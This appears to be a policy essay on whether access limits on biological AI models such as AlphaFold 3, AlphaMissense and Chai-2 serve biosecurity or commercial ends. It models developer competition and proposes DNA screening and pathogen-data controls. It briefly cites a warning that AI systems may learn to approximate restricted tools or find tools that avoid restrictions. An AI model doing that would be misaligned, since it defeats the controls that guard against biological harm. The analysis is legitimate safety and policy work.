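Curtis and colleagues supported their comment with a two-minute survey. They first offered it at European RosettaCon, a conference in Denmark in mid-November 2024, through a QR code on the auditorium screen. They then shared it on a Slack workspace open to all Rosetta Commons members. About three-quarters of the responses came during the conference, and most respondents were from Europe. People could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

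Roughly half of the 53 people who answered the survey's question about published research had come across at least one paper or preprint whose safety or security implications concerned them. Fifty-four people answered whether it is sometimes justified to limit access to protein design tools for safety or security reasons, and their opinions were spread broadly across the options. Of the 51 people who answered whether the justifications for past limits had been credible, most said they had not.

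The survey suggests that a developer with a sincere safety reason would have trouble convincing many protein designers. It doesn't show that protein designers oppose biosecurity measures, because a respondent could accept limits in principle and still disbelieve the reasons given for the ones introduced so far.

The respondents were a small, self-selected sample of a consortium with hundreds of members in more than 100 laboratories. Curtis and colleagues noted that respondents may mainly have been users of these tools rather than developers, and users bear the inconvenience of a closed model. Respondents also knew that their answers might support a comment to the government, which gave opponents of restriction an extra reason to take part. The organisers had also taken a side. Jeffrey Gray, the director of Rosetta Commons, endorsed the comment and had signed the open letter about AlphaFold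 3. Bryce Johnson, one of the comment's four authors, had published an article criticising AlphaFold 3's release.

The question about credibility covered all past limits together, so it is unclear which ones people had in mind. The most prominent dispute that year was over AlphaFold 3, whose developer had not defended the secrecy on biosecurity grounds.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, its London spin-off for drug discovery. AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of proteins, and the new model also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. Scientists had been able to download AlphaFold 2 and build on it, but they could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website called AlphaFold Server.

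DeepMind explained its biosecurity work the same day in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues. The company said it had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from DNA synthesis to national security. Its responsible development team assessed the model's risks and benefits with outside help, and an internal safety council reviewed the assessment. The team also compared AlphaFold 3 with resources that were already available, including the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes viral protein structures. It concluded that the model "can be safely released" and did not materially increase risk compared with other available tools for predicting structures.

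The one AlphaFold Server limit aimed at a biological hazard was DeepMind's block on a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues explained that the block was a trial of screening methods that more powerful models might need later, and they did not claim that AlphaFold 3 needed it.

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for keeping the code private. Its head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, told a *Nature* reporter that the company wanted scientists to benefit without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*). The server's main restrictions matched this aim. Users could make only ten predictions a day, for non-commercial purposes, and could not enter their own candidate drugs.

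In the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues argued that outsiders could not check the paper's claims, especially about drug-like molecules. *Nature* had published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm, but they expected turning it into a working program to take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. The ten accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought that work described in so little detail belonged in a company announcement, not a scientific journal. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

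*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, brought biosecurity into the argument over the code. In a statement to Retraction Watch for *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), she listed "the potential implications for biosecurity" among many factors that the journal considers when authors want to withhold code. She was describing general policy and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case. Johnson nevertheless took her to be suggesting a safety reason, and objected that DeepMind had never given one. *AlphaFold 3 angst*, in the trade publication GEN, reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, had told journalists that the model's benefits far outweighed its marginal biosecurity risks.

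AlphaFold 3 is therefore a poor example of a developer using biosecurity as an excuse for commercial secrecy, although sceptics often cite it. DeepMind said that the model was safe and that the company wanted to protect a business. The episode does show that someone other than the developer can supply a safety justification for a commercial restriction. Here it was a journal that had to explain an exception to its own rules.

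DeepMind soon partly conceded. Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic said they were working to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months, and the server's daily allowance rose to 20 predictions. The code and weights came out on 11 November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024).

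The new terms protected much the same interests. Google DeepMind offers the weights of *AlphaFold 3* only to non-commercial organisations, such as universities, and reserves the right to refuse anyone, according to its request form. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation, use the model for commercial work, or use its predictions to train a similar model. The key conditions on the form do not mention pathogens or dangerous uses. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* show that DeepMind imposed similar terms on AlphaGenome, a later model of DNA. This suggests that the terms reflect a standard company policy more than a judgement about the hazards of each model.

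Some of these terms could still help biosecurity. Google puts a unique identifier in each copy of the weights and records who downloaded it, so it might be able to trace a leaked copy. But the server's block on viral sequences, the one limit aimed at a hazard, does not affect copies that scientists run elsewhere. Releasing the weights therefore made the block easier to avoid, while the ban on commercial use remained.

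### The reproductions of AlphaFold 3

By November 2024 other developers had built models similar to AlphaFold 3. The start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1, whose weights anyone could download, and the Chinese company ByteDance had produced Protenix. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 after four months of work. In their own tests it was as accurate as AlphaFold 3, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*.

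Some of the reproductions have done less well in independent comparisons. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, describes the later Boltz-2 as competitive with Chai-1 and Protenix but a little behind AlphaFold 3, particularly at predicting how antibodies bind their targets. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that three newer models beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests, though many earlier claims of this kind had failed under scrutiny. Tamarind has a commercial interest in the subject, so its results need confirmation.

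The MIT team built Boltz-1 because DeepMind had confined AlphaFold 3 to academic research and the team wanted an open model that companies could use, as Ouyang explains in *Democratizing science*. Drug companies wanted one too, and five of them together trained OpenFold3, another reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on their private data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the industry embraced OpenFold3 even before its official release. A commercial restriction frustrates many capable people with legitimate work to do, so far fewer scientists would have had a reason to build a replacement if DeepMind had blocked only dangerous uses.

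Google DeepMind first released the code for *AlphaFold 3* under a non-commercial licence. By June 2026 the model's repository offered the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but the company still required people to request the weights and accept separate terms.

### AlphaMissense

DeepMind did give a safety reason for limiting its release of AlphaMissense in September 2023. The model predicts whether changing one amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. DeepMind published the code and a large set of predictions for human proteins, but withheld the weights to prevent "potentially unsafe applications". Its responsible AI team and an anonymous outside biosafety expert assessed the decision, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report that Johnson cites.

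DeepMind may have worried, for example, that someone would use the model to score mutations in viruses. A model that recognises which changes damage a protein might help someone find changes that a virus can tolerate. Withholding the weights makes this harder, while geneticists can still look up the published predictions for human proteins. This is a reasonable case for the limit, but outsiders can't judge it properly without knowing which applications worried DeepMind or what its outside expert advised.

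The limit may also have prevented very little. Curtis and colleagues point out that GEMME, one of the most effective models for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, takes minutes to train on an ordinary laptop. GEMME dates from 2019, four years before AlphaMissense. This weakens the case for the precaution, but DeepMind may still have sincerely believed it would help.

Johnson, though a critic, does not reject this kind of limit. He argued that if DeepMind was worried about AlphaFold 3, it should have released the model as it had released AlphaMissense, by sharing the code but not a finished copy. Researchers could then rebuild the model, at considerable expense, and check DeepMind's claims about it. A well-funded attacker could rebuild it too, so the arrangement mainly keeps out people with little money or expertise.

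### Companies that give no safety reason

Chai Discovery also became more restrictive as its models improved. Anyone could download Chai-1, but when the company announced Chai-2 in June 2025, it offered early access only to "select partners". The company reported that nearly 20% of the Chai-2 antibody designs it tested worked, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier methods, and that the model had solved in hours a problem on which someone had already spent more than $5 million.

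In its announcement, Chai gave no biosecurity reason for restricting access, although it has a use policy. It could plausibly have cited safety, because a model that designs proteins to bind a chosen target raises a more obvious biosecurity concern than one that predicts structures. The company was addressing drug makers that wanted better and cheaper research and would pay for an advantage over their rivals.

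In February 2026, Isomorphic published a 27-page report on the performance of IsoDDE, its drug-design system and successor to AlphaFold 3, but disclosed little about how the system works. Jaderberg, by then Isomorphic's president, said the company had no plans to reveal the "secret sauce", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds.

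Both examples count against the idea that companies generally need biosecurity as an excuse, since a company that wants to keep a model secret can usually do so without one. An excuse is most useful to a company that also wants something scientists expect openness in return for, such as a paper in a leading journal. AlphaMissense appeared in *Science* and AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*, while Chai and Isomorphic described their closed models in their own technical reports. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that safety reasons deserve the closest scrutiny when a company gives them while asking for an exception to a journal's rules.

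### Why a mixed motive may not matter

Defenders of closed models can reply that an attacker without access to Chai-2 can't misuse it, whatever Chai's reasons for restricting access. Developers often have several motives at once, and a profitable precaution can still work. Profit may even make it last longer, because a company short of money is more likely to drop a safeguard that costs money than one that brings in revenue.

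This is a good argument for judging limits by their effects, but a profitable restriction protects the public only when the safer choice also brings in more revenue. The restriction on Chai-2 gives the company little reason to vet paying customers, and it may exclude a university group working on a vaccine.

Misleading safety claims can also make honest ones less credible. A developer that discovers a real hazard needs other laboratories to take its warning seriously, and perhaps to hold back similar models. Researchers who have come to see "biosecurity" as a cover for commercial interests are less likely to do so. Curtis and colleagues therefore want developers to be more open about how they decide what to withhold. A developer could disclose the kind of hazard it found, the people it consulted and the conditions under which it would release the model, without revealing the dangerous details.

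### A test for separating the motives

A limit is more likely to be motivated by biosecurity than by commercial secrecy if the developer would keep it even if it lost money, and if it mainly affects hazardous uses rather than all uses.

The reasoning behind the question about money can be written as a simple inequality. Let V be the money that a limit brings the developer, which is negative if the limit costs more than it earns. Let S be the most that the developer would pay to keep the limit for other reasons, such as conviction, reputation or fear of a lawsuit. The developer keeps the limit if

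V + S > 0

Suppose that secrecy earns a company $5 million. The company will keep its model closed even if S is zero, so we can't infer from its decision how much it cares about safety. But if a limit costs the company $1 million and it keeps the limit anyway, S must be more than $1 million. S also determines how long the limit should last. If S is zero, the company will drop the limit as soon as the limit costs it money. If S is $2 million, the company will keep the limit until it costs more than that. We can't tell from this test whether the company acts from conviction or concern for its reputation, because S includes both.

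Outsiders seldom know these amounts, but they can watch what a developer does when secrecy becomes less valuable, for example after rivals release similar models. They can also see whom a limit affects. A company protecting its revenue will tend to restrict competitors and commercial users, while one worried about misuse should concentrate on pathogens, toxins and users it can't identify. But a broad limit doesn't prove a commercial motive. Curtis and colleagues note that a string of amino acids doesn't show what the user intends, so a developer may be unable to block dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones.

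The main restrictions on AlphaFold 3 look commercial, because they apply to drug discovery and rival models and protect Isomorphic's business. The later change to the code's licence also fits a commercial motive, since rivals had by then made the code less valuable, although DeepMind may have had other reasons. The block on viral sequences does target a hazard and earns nothing, but it costs so little that S need only be slightly above zero to explain it.

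AlphaMissense is harder to classify. DeepMind withheld the weights, which prevents nearly all new uses, but published predictions that preserve much of the benefit for human genetics. This is some evidence that it tried to separate helpful uses from harmful ones. Nothing suggests the decision cost DeepMind money, so it doesn't show how much the company would give up for safety. Evo 2 is clearer evidence of a non-commercial motive, because Arc Institute removed particular viruses from the training data of a model it gave away.

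The restrictions on Chai-2 and IsoDDE don't count as self-imposed limits, because they are broad and probably profitable, and neither company presented them as safety measures when it announced its model. Chai would provide better evidence if it opened Chai-2 to any paying customer. It would then have to decide whether to screen users and designs for biological hazards, and it would lose revenue from each customer it turned away.

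## The argument that competition will wear the limits down

If a developer keeps a limit only because secrecy is profitable, the limit will probably end when a rival gives away something just as good. The pessimistic argument about competition also applies to developers that would give up some money for safety. Only the developer that restricts its model loses users or performance, while everyone benefits from the added safety, including rivals that gave up nothing. A single unrestricted model of similar ability can undo that safety. A developer that expects a rival to release such a model may conclude that its own restraint would achieve nothing.

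Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Everyone in a group would be better off if all cooperated, but each member expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that a company that spends less on safety can develop its systems faster and move ahead of its rivals, which then have a reason to spend less too. They called this a race to the bottom but thought companies could avoid it.

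### Safety as a weakest-link good

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists usually assume that contributions add up, so that more from one person makes up for less from another. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount that everyone gets. If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others have built. The opposite is a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, one success may be enough for everybody.

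An attacker can choose the least restricted model that will do the job, so one developer's limits may offer little protection if others don't adopt them. But if the unrestricted models are much worse than the restricted ones, the leading developer's limits still deny the attacker something, at least until others catch up.

There is some hope for weakest-link goods, because a landowner who neglects the wall gets flooded too and can't rely on the neighbours to make up for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this reasoning in experiments where players took turns to contribute. As the theory predicted, players left the work to others least often with weakest-link goods and most often with best-shot goods.

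The comparison with developers is imperfect because a developer whose model contributed to a pandemic would suffer only a tiny part of the damage, and relaxing its limits might even win it customers. The number of developers also matters. If each of 20 developers has a 95% chance of keeping a limit, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### An example with two developers

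A small example with illustrative numbers shows when competition would lead developers to drop their limits. Two developers sell similar models, and each earns 10. Restricting a model costs its developer 2. If only one developer restricts its model, it loses a further 3 to its rival as customers switch. Any unrestricted release causes each developer an expected loss of L from misuse, including damage to their reputations and their distress at having contributed. A second unrestricted release adds nothing to L, because an attacker needs only one model.

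| | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restricts** | 8 each | Developer 5 − L, rival 13 − L |
| **Developer does not restrict** | Developer 13 − L, rival 5 − L | 10 − L each |

If the rival doesn't restrict, a developer bears L either way, so restricting always leaves it 5 worse off. If the rival does restrict, the developer gets 8 by restricting and 13 − L by not restricting, so it prefers to restrict only if L is more than 5.

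When L is below 2, both developers earn more with two unrestricted models than with two restricted ones. Mutual restraint may still greatly benefit everyone else, because L leaves out the harm to the rest of the world. For a start-up with few assets, L could stay below 2 even if a pandemic cost billions. Trust between developers wouldn't help while L is below 2. They would need stronger convictions, which raise L, or outside pressure.

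When L is between 2 and 5, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not restricting, whatever the other does, so neither restricts and each gets 10 − L. That is less than the 8 each would get if both restricted.

Above 5, the situation becomes an assurance game, in which each developer wants to restrict if it expects the other to do the same. Trust is then enough, but the amount of trust needed depends on L. If p is the probability that the rival will restrict, a developer should restrict when

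p > 5/L

At L = 6, a developer has to be more than 83% sure that its rival will also restrict its model, but at L = 10 it only has to be more than 50% sure. A more dangerous model can therefore be easier to restrict, provided that both developers agree on how dangerous it is.

A penalty for unrestricted release can partly replace trust. Suppose that L is 4, so that two restricted developers earn 8 each, two unrestricted ones earn 6 each, and a lone restricter earns 1 while its rival earns 9. A penalty of more than 1 removes the gain from being the first to drop limits, so mutual restraint can last. But if each developer expects the other to drop its limits, both may still do so, because a developer that restricts alone earns 1 instead of the 6 it would earn, before any penalty, by dropping its limits too. Only a penalty of more than 5 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.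 The penalty could be a fine, but a funder could also withdraw a grant, or a journal could refuse a paper.

The prisoner's dilemma in this example exists only because customers worth 3 can switch to a rival. If none switched, a developer with a restrained rival would get 8 by restricting its model and 10 − L by not restricting it, so it would restrict whenever L was above 2. That is also when the two developers together gain from restraint. Competition should therefore weaken limits most where users can easily move to another model and the limit gives them a reason to. A company selling designs to vaccine makers is in that position. A university group that gives its model away has less to lose, though it may still want virologists to use and cite its work.

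### Releases by developers who mean well

Even if no developer cared about money or prestige, one might still release a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group to act too often when any one member can act alone. This happens because the member with the most favourable view of the action decides, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

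In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action whose true value is V. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and each person acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors and V is negative, the probability that at least one person acts by mistake is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the action is harmful. One person acting alone would get it wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty, even though nobody in the model is careless or biased.

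The release of open weights fits this model well, because one group can do it alone and nobody can reverse it. The assumption of independent errors fits less well, because leading developers of biological AI models have close ties and probably make similar judgements. That reduces the chance that one of them breaks away, but also means they may all make the same mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the decision with others who could take the same step, although in biology the facts they would need to share may be dangerous. They can also privately raise their threshold for acting by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, if only one person can take the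 action, that person should act on any positive estimate of its value. If two people can, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

Requiring every developer to agree before a release would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic one could block a useful model. The historical case for conformity is also weak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support their principle. Science has often gained from people who published against their colleagues' advice. That record is reassuring about typical discoveries, but less so about a model that could help start a pandemic, where one mistake could outweigh many successes.

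### How well the field fits the theory

Far more than two developers build biological AI models, but most are not players in this game because their models pose little danger. The relevant players are the groups that could release a model with a particular hazardous ability. There may be only a handful for a genome model as large as Evo 2, but there could be hundreds for a narrow model that predicts the effects of viral mutations.

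Some developers leave out data that others already use. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences used mainly for models of pathogens. Many of these models probably help researchers track outbreaks or design vaccines, and a narrow model doesn't offer a user what a large generative one would. Still, a developer that excludes such viruses can hardly assume that others will do the same.

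Reusing open models lowers the cost of competing. About a third of the fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's database started from just four bases: ESM-2, ProtBERT, AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2. A group that wants an unrestricted model doesn't have to match the spending of the company that built the original. This concentration also offers some hope, because restraint by a few base developers could affect many later models. But it can't help with bases that are already public, and the developer of a new base with strict limits has to persuade people to give up an old one that works.

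The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose AI may shorten this process further. An AI system could use published papers, benchmark data and open-source software to approximate a restricted tool, or find another tool that avoids the restriction. More people would then be able to supply the unrestricted model in the example. The Forum describes this as something AI systems may become increasingly able to do, not as something an attacker has already done.

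National borders make penalties harder to apply. The United States and China together produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, followed by a much smaller group that includes the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. An American funder or regulator could penalize American developers for unrestricted release and leave Chinese developers unaffected. If customers or users can switch to a Chinese model, the penalty protects nobody and may move the work abroad.

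However, the number of models each country produces doesn't show that Chinese developers are less careful. Epoch AI counted models by where the organisations behind them are headquartered, and had that information for only 72% of the models. Of those, 29% came from organisations in more than one country. Researchers who build models together can share safety practices as easily as code, so developers in different countries may be less divided than the totals suggest.

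### Frontier laboratories as competitors

Frontier laboratories have begun selling to the drug companies and research institutes that developers of biological AI models also serve. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery, and named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among its customers. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* describes a competitive market in which Anthropic already had a comparable product, Claude for Life Sciences.

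GPT-Rosalind is a language model that can do some of the work of specialist biological AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, in which the model had to predict what unpublished RNA sequences would do and generate new ones. Measured against 57 earlier scores from human experts, its best attempts out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile at prediction and around the 84th at generation. Taking the best of ten overstates how well the model usually performs, and OpenAI chose and published the result. Still, it suggests that specialist start-ups can no longer assume they won't have to compete with language models.

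Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 it launched an application that connects its models to research software (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists*, 2026). It has also bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, and opened its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco area, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Launches In-House Biology Lab To Accelerate AI-Led Drug Discovery*. Its head of life sciences said the company was not running clinical trials and would concentrate on areas the drug industry might not pursue. This may reassure its pharmaceutical customers, but not companies that sell biological models.

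These new competitors also set limits. OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind only to approved business customers in the United States. These customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users. No law required this, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?*, a Bulgarian summary of a *TIME* article. An OpenAI spokesperson said that giving access to trusted partners let the company release more capable systems sooner while managing the risk.

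If vetting lets a company sell a more capable product earlier, the limit may cost the company little or even earn it money, and rivals have a reason to copy it. This complicates the pessimistic argument, because competition would then loosen the conditions of access before it removed vetting. A company under pressure might approve customers more readily or let approved customers ask for more.

OpenAI's later releases show mixed signs of this. In September 2026 it extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. On 30 October it released GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as its main model, GPT-6 Astra, but answers more questions that could serve either science or harm. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, compared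 with 29.2% for Astra. OpenAI is using fewer refusals to make the vetted product more useful. But the previous vetted model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, had refused only 1.8%, so refusals rose between the two versions. OpenAI also kept the same eligibility rules. The figures come from the company and from a single test, but they do not show a steady loosening of the limits.

Anthropic loosened a limit more clearly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic said it wanted to block fewer harmless requests. Competition may have contributed, because a biologist who keeps getting refusals can try another company's model. But a company without rivals would also want to answer harmless questions, so the change alone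 doesn't show which motive mattered more.

The strongest evidence for the pessimistic argument would be a developer of biological AI models dropping a biosecurity limit because a rival operated without it. Anthropic's decision does not qualify, since Fable 5 is a general-purpose model and the company gave a different reason. Google DeepMind loosened the licence for the AlphaFold 3 code after rivals had reproduced the model several times, but the original restriction was mainly commercial, so this case does not qualify either. A qualifying case could be hard to recognise, because a developer has little reason to announce that it gave up a safeguard to keep customers.

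### The case for cooperation

Askell and colleagues reply to the pessimistic argument with the example of drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early but don't race to the bottom on safety. They attribute this to regulation, liability and customers' demands, which make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The pessimistic argument also assumes that developers are in a race. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to cut safety to save time.

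Companies can also cooperate on a minimum safety standard and compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favor this, each of which corresponds to something in the two-developer example. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so (a high p), gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if they cooperate alone, gain little by exploiting a rival's restraint, and would all do badly if nobody cooperated.

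Leading developers of biological models meet some of these conditions. Many of them know each other, and when they publish their training data, rivals can check what they left out. A developer also loses little by excluding data on viruses its users don't work on, as EvolutionaryScale's tests of ESM3 suggest. The conditions are less favorable for models meant for virology, whose customers may want exactly the data that was excluded, and for closed models, whose limits outsiders can't easily verify. Developers who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how bad mutual carelessness would be.

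Cooperation is easier when the same developers meet repeatedly. Suppose that the two developers in the example release new models every year, L is 4, and each will abandon its limits permanently if the other does. A developer that breaks ranks gains 1 in the first year, earning 9 instead of 8, but then earns 6 instead of 8 every year afterwards. If w is the weight it gives to next year's earnings compared with this year's, restraint pays when

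1 < 2w/(1 − w)

This holds whenever w is more than one-third, so even a fairly impatient company would keep the limit.

Biological models fit this calculation only partly. A university group that releases one model and moves on to other work has no future earnings for its rivals to threaten. Retaliation would also be strange, because a developer that cares about safety would have to punish a dangerous release with one of its own. And the harm carries over from year to year, because the weights of a dangerous model remain available once somebody has published them. Developers therefore can't restore the old level of safety by agreeing to cooperate again.

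Industries have sometimes solved this problem by policing themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. This may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties. Developers of biological AI models have no comparable inspection body, and an agreement between a few leading companies would not cover the university groups that build most of the models.

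## The argument that controls belong outside the model

Competition between developers matters less if someone else does the checking. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check an order whichever model produced the design, including foreign models and models whose weights have been public for years. Many protein designers conclude that biosecurity controls belong at DNA synthesis. Some biosecurity researchers also want controls that don't depend on individual developers, but would apply them earlier, by controlling access to the small share of biological data that is most hazardous.

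### Checking designs before anyone makes them

A protein design is a string of letters or a set of coordinates, so it can't make anyone ill by itself. Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues (2026) say in *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* that design software "doesn't pose a risk" until somebody produces the proteins. That person usually has to order the protein or the DNA that encodes it, which gives a supplier the chance to refuse.

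*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the American non-profit Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), contrasts biological models with language models. A chatbot can produce disinformation that does harm as soon as people read it, but a biological model only predicts which molecules might work. Many predictions are wrong, so scientists have to make and test many candidates to find a good one. An untested design therefore helps an attacker much less than a proven recipe would.

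Several protein designers made this case at the Responsible Biodesign Workshop in January 2025. The workshop was meant to put into practice the voluntary commitments that protein designers made in 2024, which had 186 signatories by April 2025. The resulting report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* by Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, recommends work on DNA screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences, on the risks and benefits of particular design abilities, and on regular contact between scientists and policy specialists. None of these would restrict models, although a study of risky abilities could later give developers a reason to adopt a restriction.

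Rivera is the first author of the workshop report, but in the EBRC paper he accepts only part of the designers' argument. He agrees that finding a working design now takes a lot of testing, but expects less testing to be needed as models improve. He also points out that a DNA order comes late in the process, so if screening misses it, there are few later chances to stop the attack. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that existing screening tools could not reliably recognise AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, though updates greatly improved detection.

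An earlier safeguard can help even if it is much weaker than screening. If screening stops 90% of dangerous orders and an earlier measure independently stops half of all attempts, the share that gets through falls from 10% to 5%. The gain is smaller if people who can get past one can usually get past the other. Steph Guerra of RAND argues more generally for layered defences and lists four. Gene synthesis screening is part of one, and the other three are control of information, early detection, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace its source.

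Rivera favors only some upstream measures. He thinks managed access would burden university groups too much for a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated. He would not rely mainly on data exclusion either, because researchers fine-tuned the first Evo on the missing kinds of virus shortly after its release. He wants government agencies and outside experts to decide which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. Funders could then require one review before they pay for such a model and another before its release.

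This would cover models that a rule based on computing power misses. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations to train, less than 1/400 of the threshold in Biden's order. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, exceeded the threshold, although Rivera considers protein design potentially more hazardous.

NTI's *Risky Business* describes another upstream check, a proof of concept that screens what users ask a design tool to do. The screen covers tools that design proteins to bind to other proteins, including ones important to human health. Because it doesn't depend only on comparing sequences, it could catch some requests that DNA screening would miss. Like other filters on requests, it suits hosted services best.

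### Controlling the most hazardous data

The other proposal applies before anyone trains a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls proposed |
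|---|---|---|
| **BDL-0** | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| **BDL-1** | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, records of use, limits on bulk downloads |
| **BDL-2** | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Accredited users, hardware keys, watermarked data |
| **BDL-3** | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, work inside a secure research environment |
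| **BDL-4** | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, closer monitoring inside the secure environment |

In a secure research environment, approved scientists run their code on the data there and take away only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers already work with patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, though not for large AI training runs. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models they had trained there. A rule about data would therefore also restrict some models, because nobody could publish their weights.

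Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body. They propose the deadlines and appeals because committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on requests involving human genetic data. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists, whereas the NIH's biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that take its grants.

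The proposal drew attention in February 2026, when Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. In their own paper, Bloomfield and colleagues say only that more than 100 researchers at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. Someone could support such controls and still reject the five tiers or the new board, so the figure shows support for the general idea more than for this framework.

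Two of the paper's authors, Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, had made such decisions without a rule while working on Evo 2. Pannu told Axios that the lack of expert guidance left some developers to "make their best guess" about which data to exclude. With a common standard, a small laboratory would not have to judge the hazards of viruses it has never studied.

A standard with legal force would also change the competition between developers. In the earlier example, a developer lost customers to its rival because only it restricted its model. If both could get hazardous data only on the same terms, neither would lose customers by following them. The standard could even make open release safer, because people who downloaded a model would find it harder to get the data they needed to restore a missing ability.

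This relief would be incomplete, because the proposal covers only newly created data. The viral genomes that Arc Institute left out of Evo 2 are already public, so it will face the same question with its next model whether or not Congress acts. Some of the proposal's authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans, and the model became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen. That supports their premise that data create abilities, but it also shows how much a user can do with data that would stay public under any new rule.

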